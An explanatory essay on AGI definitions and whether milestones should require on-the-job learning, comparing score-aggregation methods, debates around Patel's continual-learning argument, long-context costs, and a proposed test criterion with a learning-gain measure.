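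Burnell and colleagues set no official pass mark, but they hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match human generality. They treat learning and memory as separate faculties. An agent that ignores the correction about net prices has failed at learning, while one that gets the next invoice right but gets another wrong a month later has failed at memory. The framework also counts removing outdated information as an ability. Its list of learning abilities does not require any delay between lesson and test, though a footnote adds that robust systems should retain new skills over time. A fixed agent could therefore do well on learning tests that fit into one session, but it would fail any memory test that spanned two sessions.

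Nobody can apply the framework in full yet, because good tests are missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) launched a public contest to build them. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the prize for executive functions and lists learning among the contest's five faculties. A contest can produce tests quickly, but each test still needs results from people and an independent check before it can support a conclusion.

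### The ten-domain profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It breaks these abilities down using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to more than a century of test results. Factor analysis finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

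According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and form ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
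| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
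| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Memory storage is the domain closest to on-the-job learning. To test it, an evaluator presents some information, gives the system 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, and then asks about the information in a new session with external tools such as internet search switched off. Eight of the ten points are for recall. The system has to remember which name belongs to which face or voice, the plot of a 3,000-word story or a film, and what it discussed with a user last week. It must also reproduce a phone number or a diagram exactly, and recall a set of 10 to 20 words with at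 least 90% accuracy.

The other two points are for abilities closer to learning a job. For the first, the system must apply a user's preferences and corrections a week later without a reminder. The rule about net prices would be an example. For the second, the user teaches the system a procedure, such as three steps for cleaning a certain kind of dataset, and a week later asks it to clean one without repeating the steps.

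A fixed agent scores 0 on all of this, so it cannot total more than 90 points. The result for an agent with notes depends on how the grader classifies its notes file. If the file counts as an external tool, the grader must switch it off, and the agent becomes a fixed agent during the test. If the file counts as part of the system, the agent can look up the phone number and may score well.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage may not apply to later products, such as Meta's Muse Wonder, whose claimed memory lasts months. Hendrycks and colleagues intend people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available, so anyone can produce a newer score. Two graders may disagree, so a published score should come with the tasks, the answers and the rule on using notes.

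### What the average hides

Suppose a system gets full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage. The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain percentages:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

The geometric mean multiplies the ten percentages and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

The arithmetic mean lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another, while a zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the system in the 90% case would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

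Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a replacement that covers both kinds of mean. For domain percentages s₁ to s₁₀, it starts from the formula:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak domains pull down even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 only because of this substitution; the true value is 0. The substitution affects the final score less. For nine perfect domains and one zero, the final score is 38% with the substitution and 36% without it.

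As evidence for the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than the ordinary average to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales have no reason to agree. A better check is to see how each method treats a gradual improvement in memory storage while the other nine domains stay at 100%:

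| Memory storage | Average | Geometric mean | Coherence score | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 77% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 93% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first 10% of memory storage is a single point, which a system could earn by remembering short pieces of text such as phone numbers and limericks. That point lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 79% and doubles the coherence score. For GPT-5, it would raise the geometric mean from 0 to about 49%, but the average only from 57% to 58%. The stricter methods penalize a missing ability, but once memory reaches 50%, they hide the weakness almost as well as the average does.

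If general intelligence means having no serious gap, requiring a minimum score in every domain fits the definition better than any kind of mean. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes such a scheme, which groups tests into families such as learning and memory and requires a system's worst result in each family to clear a threshold. With a threshold of 50% in each of the ten domains, GPT-5 would fail five: working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing and speed. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also requires improvement. A system reaches its "self-improving" level only if its capability per unit of resources keeps rising for at least seven days in a row in at least one domain, which a fixed agent could not achieve however well it scored elsewhere.

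Letting strengths compensate for weaknesses still has some merit. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories, but he kept a normal IQ, and few people would say he had lost his intelligence. He could hardly have learned a new office job, though. An AI that scores zero on memory storage might therefore pass a test of intelligence in the everyday sense, but it should fail a test of whether it can replace an employee.

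All the methods agree at 100%, but the choice of method matters at lower thresholds, such as the 95% that a system must exceed in the Manifold market on this definition. A fixed agent cannot score that high. However, a system could score 98% and still fail the two tests closest to learning a job, which cover users' preferences and taught procedures. A forecaster who cares about on-the-job learning should explicitly require a pass on both.

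### Other objections to the profile

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage still gets nine points from the two, although speed hardly makes up for forgetting everything. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) shows how far reasonable weights can differ. It draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would get 50%.

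Reynolds also criticises testing a system only once. The memory tests partly address this criticism because they include delays. In the other nine domains, one good result is weak evidence of what a changing agent can still do, because later training can erase earlier abilities. The evaluator would have to repeat the whole profile after updates to such an agent.

A deeper disagreement is whether tests should give credit for workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts and searchable document stores as "capability contortions" that hide a model's lack of lasting memory. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and cannot hold weeks of experience, and they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights instead. Morris and colleagues would judge a system only by what it achieves, not by how it does so. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the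 whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

For an employer, the whole system, including the agent's notes, is the right thing to test because that system will do the work. But when the agent can use notes, recalling last week's phone number only shows that it can search a file. Applying a preference at the right moment still tests more than file search, because the agent has to recognise when the preference matters. The best solution is to run the memory tests with and without notes and publish both results.

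Burnell and colleagues also rightly complain that earlier efforts, including this one, lack solid comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would probably fail to recall 20 words two days after seeing them once. Without scores from real people, nobody knows whether a typical adult would get 95% or 70%. A system could outscore most well-educated adults and still fall short of "AGI".

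Finally, Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests made for people may not suit machines. Among people, an exact memory for words may go along with other mental strengths, but a computer file stores words perfectly and has no other ability. This is another reason to give more weight to tests in which the system must use what it remembers.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

A contract needs a condition that a court or auditor can check. A forecast needs a fixed scale and a threshold. Researchers planning their work need a profile that shows which ability is missing. Policymakers need to know which risks a system brings. Morris and colleagues link job losses to the Expert level and the most extreme dangers to the levels above it.

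| Definition | Could a fixed agent pass? | Purpose it serves best | What the user must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter: most economically valuable work | Possibly, if instructions can replace experience | Policy on jobs | A list of work, a measure of "most" and a judge |
| $100 billion in returns | Yes | Contracts | An auditor and accounting rules |
| "Figure things out" | Yes | None of the four; it helps founders think about products | A task, a threshold and a judge |
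| Agent worth running continuously | Yes, for repetitive work | Forecasting demand for agents | A price, a running time and a range of tasks |
| Levels of AGI | Unclear, because learning within one session may count | Policy on risk | A set of tasks and the share to pass |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Not if the memory tests span sessions | Research planning | Tests of learning and results from people |
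| Ten-domain profile | Not at 100%, but it can reach 90% | Forecasting, and finding gaps in research | A minimum for memory storage and a rule on notes |
| Minimum in every family of tests | Not if learning or lasting memory is one of the families | Research planning | Thresholds and tests for each family |

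## Deciding whether to require learning on the job, and wording the requirement

A fixed agent, which keeps nothing from one session to the next, can satisfy several well-known definitions of general intelligence. Whether a milestone should exclude such an agent depends first on what claim the milestone is meant to support. If a company claims that its agent can replace an employee, the test has to cover learning. If the claim is only that AI will transform the economy, learning may not matter, since steam engines transformed the economy without being able to learn.

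Many claims fall in between, and for those the answer depends on whether AI can do most office work without learning on the job. Dwarkesh Patel has argued since June 2025 that it cannot. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also describes a growing sense that learning on the job is among the widest gaps between people and AI. But several researchers have replied to Patel, rejecting different steps of his argument.

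### Patel's argument

In his June 2025 essay, Patel thinks workers are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. His video editors became good by noticing small things about him and his audience, without anyone having to design exercises for them.

Language models do not improve in this way. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might also start at five, but would improve. Patel did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, then improved once he had rewritten a paragraph and shown it the result. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had learned. Summaries were a poor substitute.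 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an optimisation that it and Patel had worked out together, because its summary left out the reason for it.

He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has to play from those instructions alone. He estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point.

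The obvious remedy is to train the missing skills into the model before release. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI soon. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, he reasons, the preparation is pointless, because people do not have to rehearse every program they might ever need. Otherwise, AGI is not close.

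Patel grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, but objects that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company or laboratory. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because a training run for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, followed by another for the next small task, would cost more than it was worth.

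*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay, adds that some jobs are hard to practise through reinforcement learning, which works well when a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Developers can copy a software project a thousand times, but they cannot send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. They have to build imitations of such sites instead, which is slow, although Patel expects AI to get good at it. Developers cannot build an adequate imitation of starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result arrives after months or years, and nobody can replay events to find out which action made the difference. An agent in such a job has to learn from a few ambiguous experiences, whereas current training methods need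 enormous numbers of clear ones.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast, according to Transformer. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed give a more general reason for the same conclusion in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. A cheap way to train every skill in advance would weaken Patel's argument but not theirs, because they think no amount of preparation could be enough. They have a stake in this argument, having founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep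 learning.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Existing methods, including the newest designs, still rely on people to prepare the data.

### What the critics deny

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI doesn't have to learn as people do. He compares the industry to engineers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, though not in the human way, and thinks that scaling up existing systems will be enough. He points to the improvement he had found in ChatGPT's memory feature and to how quickly models pick up subtle context. He also denies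 that AGI requires drop-in replacements for human workers. Lambert therefore objects to the idea that AI progress must wait for a new way of learning, not to testing whether an agent learns.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that users do have ways to teach a model. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he proposes fixes for most of Patel's complaints. Patel could start each session with a curated set of his own rewritten paragraphs. He could give the reason for an optimisation in a code comment, which the agent would see before deleting anything. Even the saxophone teacher would do better than Patel suggests if she could give the student millions of tokens of notes and send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as she liked.

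Mowshowitz also points out that training people is expensive. Many employees bring in no net profit for years, and a doctor needs college, medical school and then a residency that hospitals run at a loss. Few companies have invested anything comparable in a single AI worker, so poor results from a hundred hours of tinkering do not show what is possible. This is a fair criticism of Patel's evidence, but in most of these fixes a person does part of the learning by noticing what went wrong, deciding what to record and putting it where the model will find it. Mowshowitz could accept this and still reject Patel's conclusion about the economy, because he thinks that if models stopped improving, firms would rearrange their work around what the models could do.

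In a reply to Patel's first essay, Ryan Greenblatt disputed two steps in its argument. Patel had dismissed reinforcement learning as unlike the deliberate way people learn. Greenblatt guesses that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. AI judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each example, but he considers both to be differences of degree and thinks both are shrinking. He also thinks that better learning may well come through the context and not through fine-tuning at all.

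Greenblatt's other objection was that on most useful tasks, agents are held back by something else before lack of experience matters. In software engineering, he wrote, agents could not yet match a person who had three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting independently rather than because they lacked experience. A year later, the Dwarkesh Podcast essay acknowledged that AI was solving more ambitious problems over longer and longer stretches. As agents overcome these other limits, missing experience should account for a larger share of the remaining failures, so Greenblatt's objection is a weaker reason to leave learning out of a test today than it was in 2025.

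Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* challenges the claim that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. It suggests that AI would first become superhuman at AI research and then produce an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover a method that people have failed to find for most of a century. His reply is not conclusive, because engineers often build machines that do things the engineers cannot. But the plan also depends on his main point, that AI needs a better way to learn before it can do every job.

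Dario Amodei of Anthropic denies that the inability to learn on the job blocks much. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel's early 2026 interview with him, he said that training gives models far broader knowledge than any employee has, and that learning within the context works like a slightly weaker, shorter-lived version of learning on the job. Together they might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He answered the dilemma about practice environments by saying that Anthropic uses varied practice to try to build general ability, not to cover every skill, just as it doesn't show a model every possible sentence. That general ability could include learning quickly in a new setting.

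Amodei supported his view with the example of programming, where he said engineers rarely complain that Claude has not worked at the company for a year, because it can read the codebase and learn in one session what a new colleague might need six months to absorb. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of the work, and few other jobs have one.

This exchange best explains the disagreement. An agent can read whatever a firm has written down, but it has to learn the rest from how people react to its work. Amodei's examples come from a job where the knowledge is largely written down, and Patel's come from one where much of it has to be learned from those reactions, so both could be right about the work they know. A test of learning should therefore use a job in which much of the knowledge is unwritten.

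Patel's strongest argument is the one about firm-specific skills. None of the replies shows that developers could train these skills in advance, and the best replies are instead that an agent could pick them up from its context. The dilemma is weaker. A company that expected a humanlike learner in three years would still teach its models to use Excel now, because customers will pay for that in the meantime. Its spending on practice environments is therefore weak evidence of what it expects later.

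It makes sense to require learning when a milestone is meant to show that AI can fill a job, and to leave it out when the milestone concerns revenue, output or the number of tasks done, which can be counted directly. An AI that meets the requirement may still lack general intelligence. Patel expects AI companies to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and then find that something else is missing.

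### Could a long context replace learning?

Amodei's position invites a calculation. Employees often take six months to become worth their salary, so perhaps an agent could keep six months of work in its context and never need to learn in any other way. Six months is about 125 working days of eight hours. If an hour of work produces 10,000 tokens of text, the total is:

1,000 hours × 10,000 tokens = 10 million tokens

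The hourly figure is an assumption, but another estimate is close to it. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. The total, rounded up to 100,000 a day, comes to 12.5 million tokens in 125 days.

In January 2026, Transformer reported that several companies offered context windows of one to two million tokens. Six months of work would fill between five and ten of them. Epoch AI found that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year, which would close that gap in six to eight months, but the pace seems not to have lasted. Google's two-million-token Gemini 1.5 Pro was already an old model by January 2026, and Patel told Amodei that windows had stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. Amodei replied that longer contexts are an engineering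 problem and that nothing fundamental prevents them. Google's experience partly supports him. It had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but, according to Epoch AI, decided not to release it because it cost too much to run.

The estimate leaves out a good deal. It counts only text at a human pace, and other ways of recording the same 1,000 hours give much larger totals:

| What the context records | Tokens per hour | Tokens in 1,000 hours |
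|---|---|---|
| Text read and thought at a human pace | 10,000 | 10 million |
| An agent's own output at 50 tokens a second | 180,000 | 180 million |
| A screen, at two images a second | 1.8 million | 1.8 billion |

The speed of 50 tokens per second is also an assumption. An agent writing nonstop at that speed would use up ten million tokens in 56 hours. The screen figures assume 250 tokens per image, as Epoch AI does. Patel's own example, a video editor, works mostly on screen and so belongs near the bottom of the table.

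A model can't necessarily use the record just because it fits in the context window. Epoch AI describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, and some lost track of what they were doing and lost a lot of money well before their contexts were full. In long conversations, models can also give too much weight to their own earlier mistakes, so users prefer to start again. Amodei suggested to Patel that such problems may arise when developers train a model on short contexts and then sell it with long ones. If so, training on longer contexts would help, but it costs more.

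A long context also adds to the cost of daily use, because the model has to consult all of it each time it acts. If a provider charges 50 cents per million tokens for text the model has already processed, a context of ten million tokens costs $5 per step, or $500 for an assignment of 100 steps. In the seventh month, the cost per step rises again, or the harness has to start discarding text from the first month.

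Finally, keeping a record of an experience does not guarantee learning from it. A remark about net prices could be one line among ten million tokens. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that people compress what they experience, and that the compression helps them apply it elsewhere. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* makes the stronger claim, in its discussion, that a model with frozen weights can choose only among the hypotheses its weights can represent, and that what a real learner would come to know may lie outside that range however long the context is.

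Not all of the omissions count against long contexts, because no employee needs a complete record. If a tenth of the text is worth keeping, six months fit into one million tokens. An agent could sort its experience during idle hours and write down the useful part, as Epoch AI also describes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* is "fairly confident" that context and memory together can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. This view is plausible because six months of selected text would fit into context windows that companies already sell, but only a trial can show whether the agent would then work like someone with six months' experience.

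### Seven ways to fail

"The agent learns on the job" is too loose to test because a company could cite any improvement as proof. A better requirement has several clauses that an agent can pass or fail separately, each ruling out a different kind of false success.

1. *The agent starts below the ceiling.* If it gets 95% of the work right on the first day, it has almost no room to improve. The agent may be excellent, but the trial says nothing about learning, and the tester needs a harder or more unusual job.
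2. *It reaches a set level within a set amount of experience.* This excludes an agent that gets there only after 50,000 examples. The author has to choose the unit, which could be assignments, corrections or hours of a manager's time. An agent that works quickly may get through a year's worth of assignments in a week, so calendar time alone is a poor measure.
3. *It keeps the improvement after a break.* The agent returns in a new session, after other work, and nobody reminds it of anything. An agent that had learned only within its context fails here, as Patel's co-writer did.
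4. *It applies what it learned to a new assignment.* An agent that stored its corrected answers and copies them will do well on repeated cases and badly on this clause.
5. *It drops what has become false.* Firms change their rules, and an agent that only ever adds notes will sooner or later follow an old one. Javed gives a human example. Some people lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, although their old way of walking had served them all their lives.
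6. *It loses no earlier ability.* This covers catastrophic forgetting in the weights, and it also covers an agent with so many notes that they distract it from work it used to do well.
7. *It stays within a cost limit.* The limit should include computing, storage, any retraining and the time people spend teaching. Without it, a vendor could pass every other clause by rereading ten million tokens at each step or by assigning three engineers to one customer. The limit need not be close to zero, because training a person is expensive too.

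The critics' positions also apply to different clauses. If Mowshowitz is right, an agent with good notes should pass the third clause easily. Greenblatt's worry about how little AI learns from each example is relevant to the second. Those who think frozen models cannot really learn should expect agents to struggle with the fourth and fifth, which require more than a stored answer.

### Changed weights or changed behaviour

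Some researchers would also require that the weights change. Sutton dismisses the memories of today's assistants because the models' "weights never change". He argues that training produced all of a language model's concepts by changing its weights, and that this process should not stop when training ends. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, as long as the system can also update its weights. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay also argues that learning has to go back into the weights, but for a practical reason. A memory store that grows with every user and every month will eventually become unmanageable.

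These are serious reasons to build such systems, but not to require weight changes in a test. A customer usually cannot inspect the weights. A weight change also does not prove learning, because a single pointless training step changes the weights and teaches nothing. In designs such as Google's Titans, it is unclear which weights should count. Epoch AI deliberately leaves the mechanism open in its definition of continual learning, because it is interested in whether a model can keep acting on new information.

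Requiring changed weights would also push developers towards a less mature method, because catastrophic forgetting remains a problem. Sutton calls it "totally curable". His cure gives every weight its own learning speed, so most weights hardly change, and keeps adding new random units so the network does not lose its ability to learn. But Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from the start, rather than apply this to an existing one. He and Sutton hope to do so in the next couple of years.

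Learning on the job also complicates safety testing. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted in Transformer, warned that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". An agent that keeps adding to its notes also differs somewhat from the one the developer tested, but people can read and delete the notes.

It is better to test behaviour and publish what changed, whether that was the notes, the weights or both. This favours neither notes nor weight updates, because if frozen models cannot learn a job, they will fail the clauses and a system that updates its weights will pass. The exception is a research programme that aims to make weight updates work. Its milestone should require the weights to change, since an agent could otherwise pass by keeping good notes.

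### How much people may help

In the saxophone story, the teacher does all the learning. She finds the mistake, works out its cause and writes the instructions, and the students only follow them. A criterion must specify how much of this work people may do, or an agent could pass the test because a vendor's engineers did the learning for it.

*Continual Learning Exam* offers a scale with five tiers, in which each tier includes the abilities of those before it.

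| Tier | What the agent does | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves and reuses experience by fixed rules | The rules and the tasks |
| 2 | Decides what to learn, when to update and how to check and revise it | Goals within one family of tasks |
| 3 | Adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields and keeps useful earlier knowledge | Goals in each field |
| 4 | Designs and carries out investigations and checks the findings | The research problem |
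| 5 | Chooses which research problems to pursue | No research agenda |

The paper places current products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex at the first tier, with signs of the second. Developers decide how memories and skills work in these products, but the agent has some choice about what to keep.

The second tier is a sensible requirement for a single job. Under the first tier, a vendor could write a rule that stores every supplier's cost code, and the agent would pass a bookkeeping test without having decided anything. The second tier still lets the manager set the work, correct it and answer questions, as with any new employee, but nobody may choose the lessons, write the notes or prepare training data.

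Patel's phrase "any white collar work" needs the third tier, because an agent that moves from bookkeeping to legal research must not depend on engineers to design a new way for it to learn. The fourth and fifth tiers describe researchers, and most people who do office jobs well would not meet them. Those tiers would suit a milestone such as an automated AI researcher, for which learning a firm's habits would be too weak a test.

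### A sample criterion

The following example uses the job of an accounts-payable clerk, who checks suppliers' invoices before a firm pays them. The job suits a test because each invoice has a right answer and much of what a clerk needs to know exists only in the firm's habits. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any existing standard.

> An agent has learned accounts-payable work if it meets all seven conditions below at a firm it has never worked for. An invoice counts as right only if the cost code, the tax, the approver and the decision to pay, query or hold it all match an answer that two experienced clerks agreed on beforehand.
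>
> 1. Before the firm gives it any feedback, the agent gets no more than 120 of 200 invoices right.
> 2. It then works on 600 invoices over six weeks, with at most ten hours of a manager's time. Afterwards it gets at least 180 of 200 new invoices right.
> 3. After two weeks of unrelated work, it gets at least 176 of another 200 invoices right in a new session, without a reminder.
> 4. It gets at least 80 of 100 employee expense claims right. It has not checked claims at this firm before, but they use the same cost codes and approval limits as the invoices.
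> 5. The manager announces one new approval limit and moves one supplier to a different cost code. The agent follows the new rules on at least 45 of the next 50 invoices they affect, and the old rules on at least 45 of 50 similar invoices they do not affect.
> 6. Its score on a fixed set of 500 general office tasks falls by no more than two percentage points between the start and the end.
> 7. Computing, storage and any retraining cost an average of no more than $2 per invoice or claim.
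>
> The manager may correct the agent's work and answer its questions. Nobody may write notes, rules or training data for it, and the vendor may not alter the product for this firm.

If an agent scores 130 on the first condition, its trial is void and doesn't count as a failure to learn. The tester should look for a firm with more unusual practices. The pass mark of 180 allows for some luck. If mistakes were independent, an agent that handles 94% of such invoices correctly in the long run would pass the second condition about 99% of the time, and one that handles 86% correctly would pass about 6% of the time. Real mistakes come in clusters, because an agent that has misunderstood a rule will get every invoice under that rule wrong. Results will therefore vary more than they would if mistakes were independent. To limit this, the 200 invoices should cover many rules, with no single rule deciding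 a large share of them.

The second half of the fifth condition tests whether the agent applies a change too broadly. If the approval limit goes up for office supplies, a careless agent might raise it for travel as well. The cost limit is based on a clerk who costs $30 an hour and checks 12 invoices an hour, or $2.50 an invoice. The agent has to be slightly cheaper. An agent that spent $5 at every step to reread six months of history would exceed that limit on its first invoice.

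An agent might succeed at one firm only because the firm's habits happen to match what the model would have done by default. An author who wants to claim that an agent can learn this job in general could repeat the trial at five firms and require the agent to pass at at least four. The tester should choose the firms after the vendor has finalized the agent's version, so that nobody can prepare the agent for them.

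## Measuring what experience adds to performance

The sample criterion for accounts-payable work compares an agent's score on 200 invoices before it gets any feedback with its score on 200 other invoices six weeks later. A rise from 110 correct to 180 could come from learning, but the later invoices may have been easier, or the vendor may have given all its customers a better model in the meantime. A tester can rule out both of these other explanations by also giving the later invoices to a fresh copy of the agent, which has the same model and harness but has never worked for the firm.

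The experienced agent's attempt is a stateful run, and the fresh copy's is a stateless run. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score, which measures what experience added. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure gain because they reset the agent before every problem, so all their runs are stateless. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* similarly argues that testing a system only at release cannot show how it will change as it learns from use.

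### What makes a task learnable

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six tasks designed around this comparison, with 301 problems in total. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 problems in a shared setting, such as a database or a series of poker hands, and the agent can carry what it learns from one problem to the next.

To measure what an agent learns from experience, a task has to meet three conditions. First, it needs headroom, meaning that any system starts well below the best possible score because the necessary knowledge was not in its training. Second, the problems must share a hidden structure that the agent can discover and reuse, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, the speaker explains that without shared structure there may be no reason to expect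 improvement. We could then learn nothing about the agent from a gain of zero. Third, the agent must get informative feedback, such as an error message or a failed test, so that it can work out the structure.

Asawa and colleagues wrote their sequences of problems from scratch. Giving an agent a few hundred problems from existing benchmarks, one after another, would have been much easier, but the designers of those benchmarks wanted varied, independent problems, so solving one teaches the agent little about the next. They also wanted to test what a model already knows, so a stronger model would score higher without learning anything. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work in the new sequences was realistic, that early problems taught something useful for later ones, and that a learner would visibly improve.

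### Forty questions about one database

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews in three categories. It writes queries to find the answers, but nobody tells it how the database is organised, and the researchers made this hard to guess. Electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", where the column "vrf" marks verified purchases. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. Some columns are decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

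The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores:

1 − (queries used / 15)

One question is how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. An agent that remembers the table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. A fresh agent needs two or three, so it scores 0.87 or 0.80. Experience raises the score much more when a fresh agent would get the answer wrong, for example by mistaking cents for dollars.

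After question 20, the database changes. Updated electronics prices appear in a new column, but the old column remains. An agent that relies on its notes will keep reading the old column and get plausible but outdated prices, with no error message. For musical instruments, review dates move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old values disappear. The second half of the task therefore tests how the agent handles drift, a change that makes some of what it learned earlier false.

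Claude Code did best on this task when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average score was 0.21 without experience and 0.55 with it, a gain of 0.34 or 0.35 depending on rounding.

### Gain as a share of the room left

A raw gain is hard to compare between tasks, because an agent that starts at 0.80 can't improve by more than 0.20. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the most that the agent could have gained:

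normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Education researchers have used the same measure for students' progress in physics courses. Suppose experience raises one agent from 0.40 to 0.55 and another from 0.80 to 0.90, on a task where the maximum is 1:

(0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 25%

(0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 50%

The second agent has the smaller raw gain but twice the normalized gain, because it removed half of its remaining errors while the first removed a quarter. Whether it learned more depends on what kind of errors it removed. If the last errors on a task are usually the hardest to fix, its higher normalized gain reflects more learning. But if the errors it removed all came from one misread date format, it may have learned only one fact.

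Normalized gain becomes unreliable when the starting score is near the maximum. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as a gain of 50%, and a fall from 0.98 to 0.97 counts as −50%, although either change could come from one lucky or unlucky answer in a hundred.

Normalized gain also depends on using the right maximum score. The database task uses a maximum of 1, which an agent could reach only by answering every question without a query. That is impossible for a question such as how many reviews an unfamiliar database contains. If each question needs at least one query, the true maximum is 0.93, and Claude Code's normalized gain rises from 44% to 48%. This correction is small, but the error could be much larger on a job where nobody knows how well a perfect worker would do.

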